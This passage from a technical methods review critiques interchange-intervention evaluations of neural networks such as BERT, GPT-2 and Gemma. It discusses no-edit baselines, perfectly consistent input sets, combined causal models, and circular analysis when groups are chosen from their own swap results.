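If the four positions are equally common, base and source share a position in a quarter of pairs, so making no edit scores about 25% in the group sorted by position. An IIA of 90% is far above that. The 98% is harder to judge, because a classifier that favoured one or two positions would also raise the no-edit score. The classifier's advantage over the position rule is convincing only if both groups contain a similar mix of positions.

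### Sets of inputs with no failed swaps

The idea of a graph goes back to the first study to use interchange interventions, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020). Geiger and colleagues looked for sets of inputs in which every swap succeeded. Each input was a pair of sentences that differed in one word, such as "tree" in one and "elm" in the other. The variable was which word is more general, and a "not" in the sentences reverses its effect on the answer.

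Geiger, Richardson and Potts ran about 7 million swaps at one site in BERT, covering every pair of examples, and found separate sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 inputs within which no swap failed. Together these sets make up about 9% of the 2,678 examples. They required each set to include both values of the variable, because a set with only one value would be vacuous.

That requirement matters a lot in this task. Changing the variable always reverses the answer, so masking can't occur. A set of 98 inputs has 4,753 pairs, and if even one input has a different value from the rest, 97 of those pairs are label-changing.

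Chance couldn't produce sets this large. If a coin flip decided whether to join each pair of *n* inputs, the expected number of fully joined sets of size *k* would be

$$
\binom{n}{k}2^{-k(k-1)/2}.
$$

(The paper's appendix omits the minus sign.) With 2,678 inputs, this is below 10⁻⁸ for any *k* above 20. The calculation rules out swaps that randomise the answer, and the requirement of two values rules out swaps that do nothing.

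In their 2021 study of BERT, Geiger and colleagues used the size of the largest such set as their main result. The task was again to decide how two sentences are related, but the sentences contained several quantifiers, such as "every" and "no". For the relation between the sentences' object noun phrases, the largest consistent set contained 383 of 1,000 inputs for BERT and seven for an LSTM, an older type of network that did much worse on the task.

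The 383 inputs are 38% of the total, but the pairs among them are less than 15% of all pairs. Geiger and colleagues also tried causal models whose variable depended on slightly different words. All of them gave smaller sets, but the one that added a noun from the sentence's subject still gave 372 inputs. The result favours the original causal model over most of these alternatives, but only barely over that one.

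Requiring perfect consistency also makes the size of a set sensitive to rare failures. If 1% of pairs fail at random, the probability that 100 given inputs have no failures among their 4,950 pairs is 0.99⁴⁹⁵⁰, or less than 1 in 10²¹. An alignment that is almost always right could therefore have only small consistent sets. Li and colleagues' 98% threshold avoids this problem.

### Different causal models for different inputs

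Pîslar and colleagues also considered perfect consistency too rigid, but they used the graph to combine causal models. If one model explains some inputs and a second explains others, they combine the two into a single model that uses different variables for different inputs. For example, a combined model of addition might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, and add Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6.

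The method builds a separate graph for each candidate model and gives each pair of inputs a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of its two swaps succeed. A group's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the average weight of its pairs. The tester sets a minimum accuracy, and the algorithm builds a group for each candidate by adding the best-connected inputs first, as long as the average stays above the minimum. The candidate with the largest group gets those inputs, and the process repeats with the rest. Any inputs left over go to the trivial model, which contains only the answer.

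This creates a trade-off between accuracy and what Pîslar and colleagues call *strength*, the share of inputs that a non-trivial causal model explains. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect accuracy but no strength, whereas using one detailed causal model for every input increases strength but lowers accuracy, because more swaps will contradict that model's predictions.

One test used GPT-2 small on logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When the required accuracy was 100%, single causal models covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. At a required accuracy of 80%, single models covered every input, so combining them gained nothing. Similarly, in the addition task at layer 7, combinations helped at required accuracies of 90% or more but not at 80%.

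Coverage needs a no-edit baseline too. The combination that covered 75% used two variables: the value of X after an optional "not", and whether that "not" is present. The first variable is true for 32 of the 64 inputs, so a swap with no effect would pass every test among them. Of the other 32 inputs, 16 have the "not", so a swap with no effect would also pass every test of the second variable among those 16. If each causal model receives one of these groups, a swap with no effect covers 48 of the 64 inputs, the same 75%. With a single causal model, it covers 50%.

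The move from 50% to 75% is therefore not evidence for the combined model. The 88% is more informative, because an unedited network would reach only 75% for those variables too. The alignments have some effect, since they reach 80% IIA over all inputs, compared with about 75% for an unedited network. But much of the coverage at 100% accuracy could come from pairs that need no change.

*Mixing Mechanisms* combines causal models by adding up the positional, lexical and reflexive signals, with weights that depend on where the items are in the list, rather than by assigning each input to one explanation. On a scale where 1 means identical probability distributions, the combined model's predictions for the small Gemma 2 model scored about 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability. Treating the positional signal as exact while keeping the other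 two lowered the score to about 0.85. So the network still uses position in the middle of the list, even where pairs fail.

### Choosing inputs after seeing the results

All the graph methods select inputs because their swaps succeeded. If a tester then reports the accuracy of those same swaps, the score is bound to be high. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to define a group and then to draw conclusions about it.

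A group of inputs with 100% accuracy can arise by chance. If a coin flip decides whether the intervention succeeds on each pair among 100 inputs, there will usually be a set of at least nine inputs in which every pair succeeds. New inputs of the same kind as those in the set would do no better than the rest.

One remedy is to test the group on held-out inputs. The tester first fixes a rule for membership, such as "the question is about one of the first three statements or the last", then applies it to inputs that weren't used in the search and runs new swaps between those that fall in the group.

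It matters that the rule doesn't use the results of the new swaps. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) studied a related problem, in which researchers cluster data into groups and then test whether the groups' averages differ. They found that standard tests produce far too many false positives, even when one data set defines the groups and a separate one tests the difference. A second sample doesn't help if the measurements being tested also decide which group each new item joins. Li and colleagues' classifiers avoid this problem because they predict the groups from the prompt or its ordinary activations. Besides checking those predictions, the test has to compare the accuracy of new swaps with that of doing nothing on the same inputs.

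A statistical correction can sometimes replace held-out data. When a tester reports the best of many candidates, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For *K* candidates and *n* independent swaps, a simple 95% margin is then

$$
\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2n}} .
$$

With 1,000 swaps, comparing 20 candidate sites instead of one raises the margin only from 4.3 to 5.8 points. Searching over groups of inputs raises it much more, because 512 prompts have 2⁵¹² possible subsets but form only 256 pairs with no prompt in common. The margin would then be about 84 points, so held-out inputs are far more practical.

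Even a group that passes this test supports a narrower claim than the original hypothesis. Asiaee shows how much the choice of interventions matters in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One simplified version agreed with the original network on 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%. Similarly, 90% accuracy on questions about the first three statements and the last one applies only to those questions, so the tester should report it alongside the accuracy for all ten positions.
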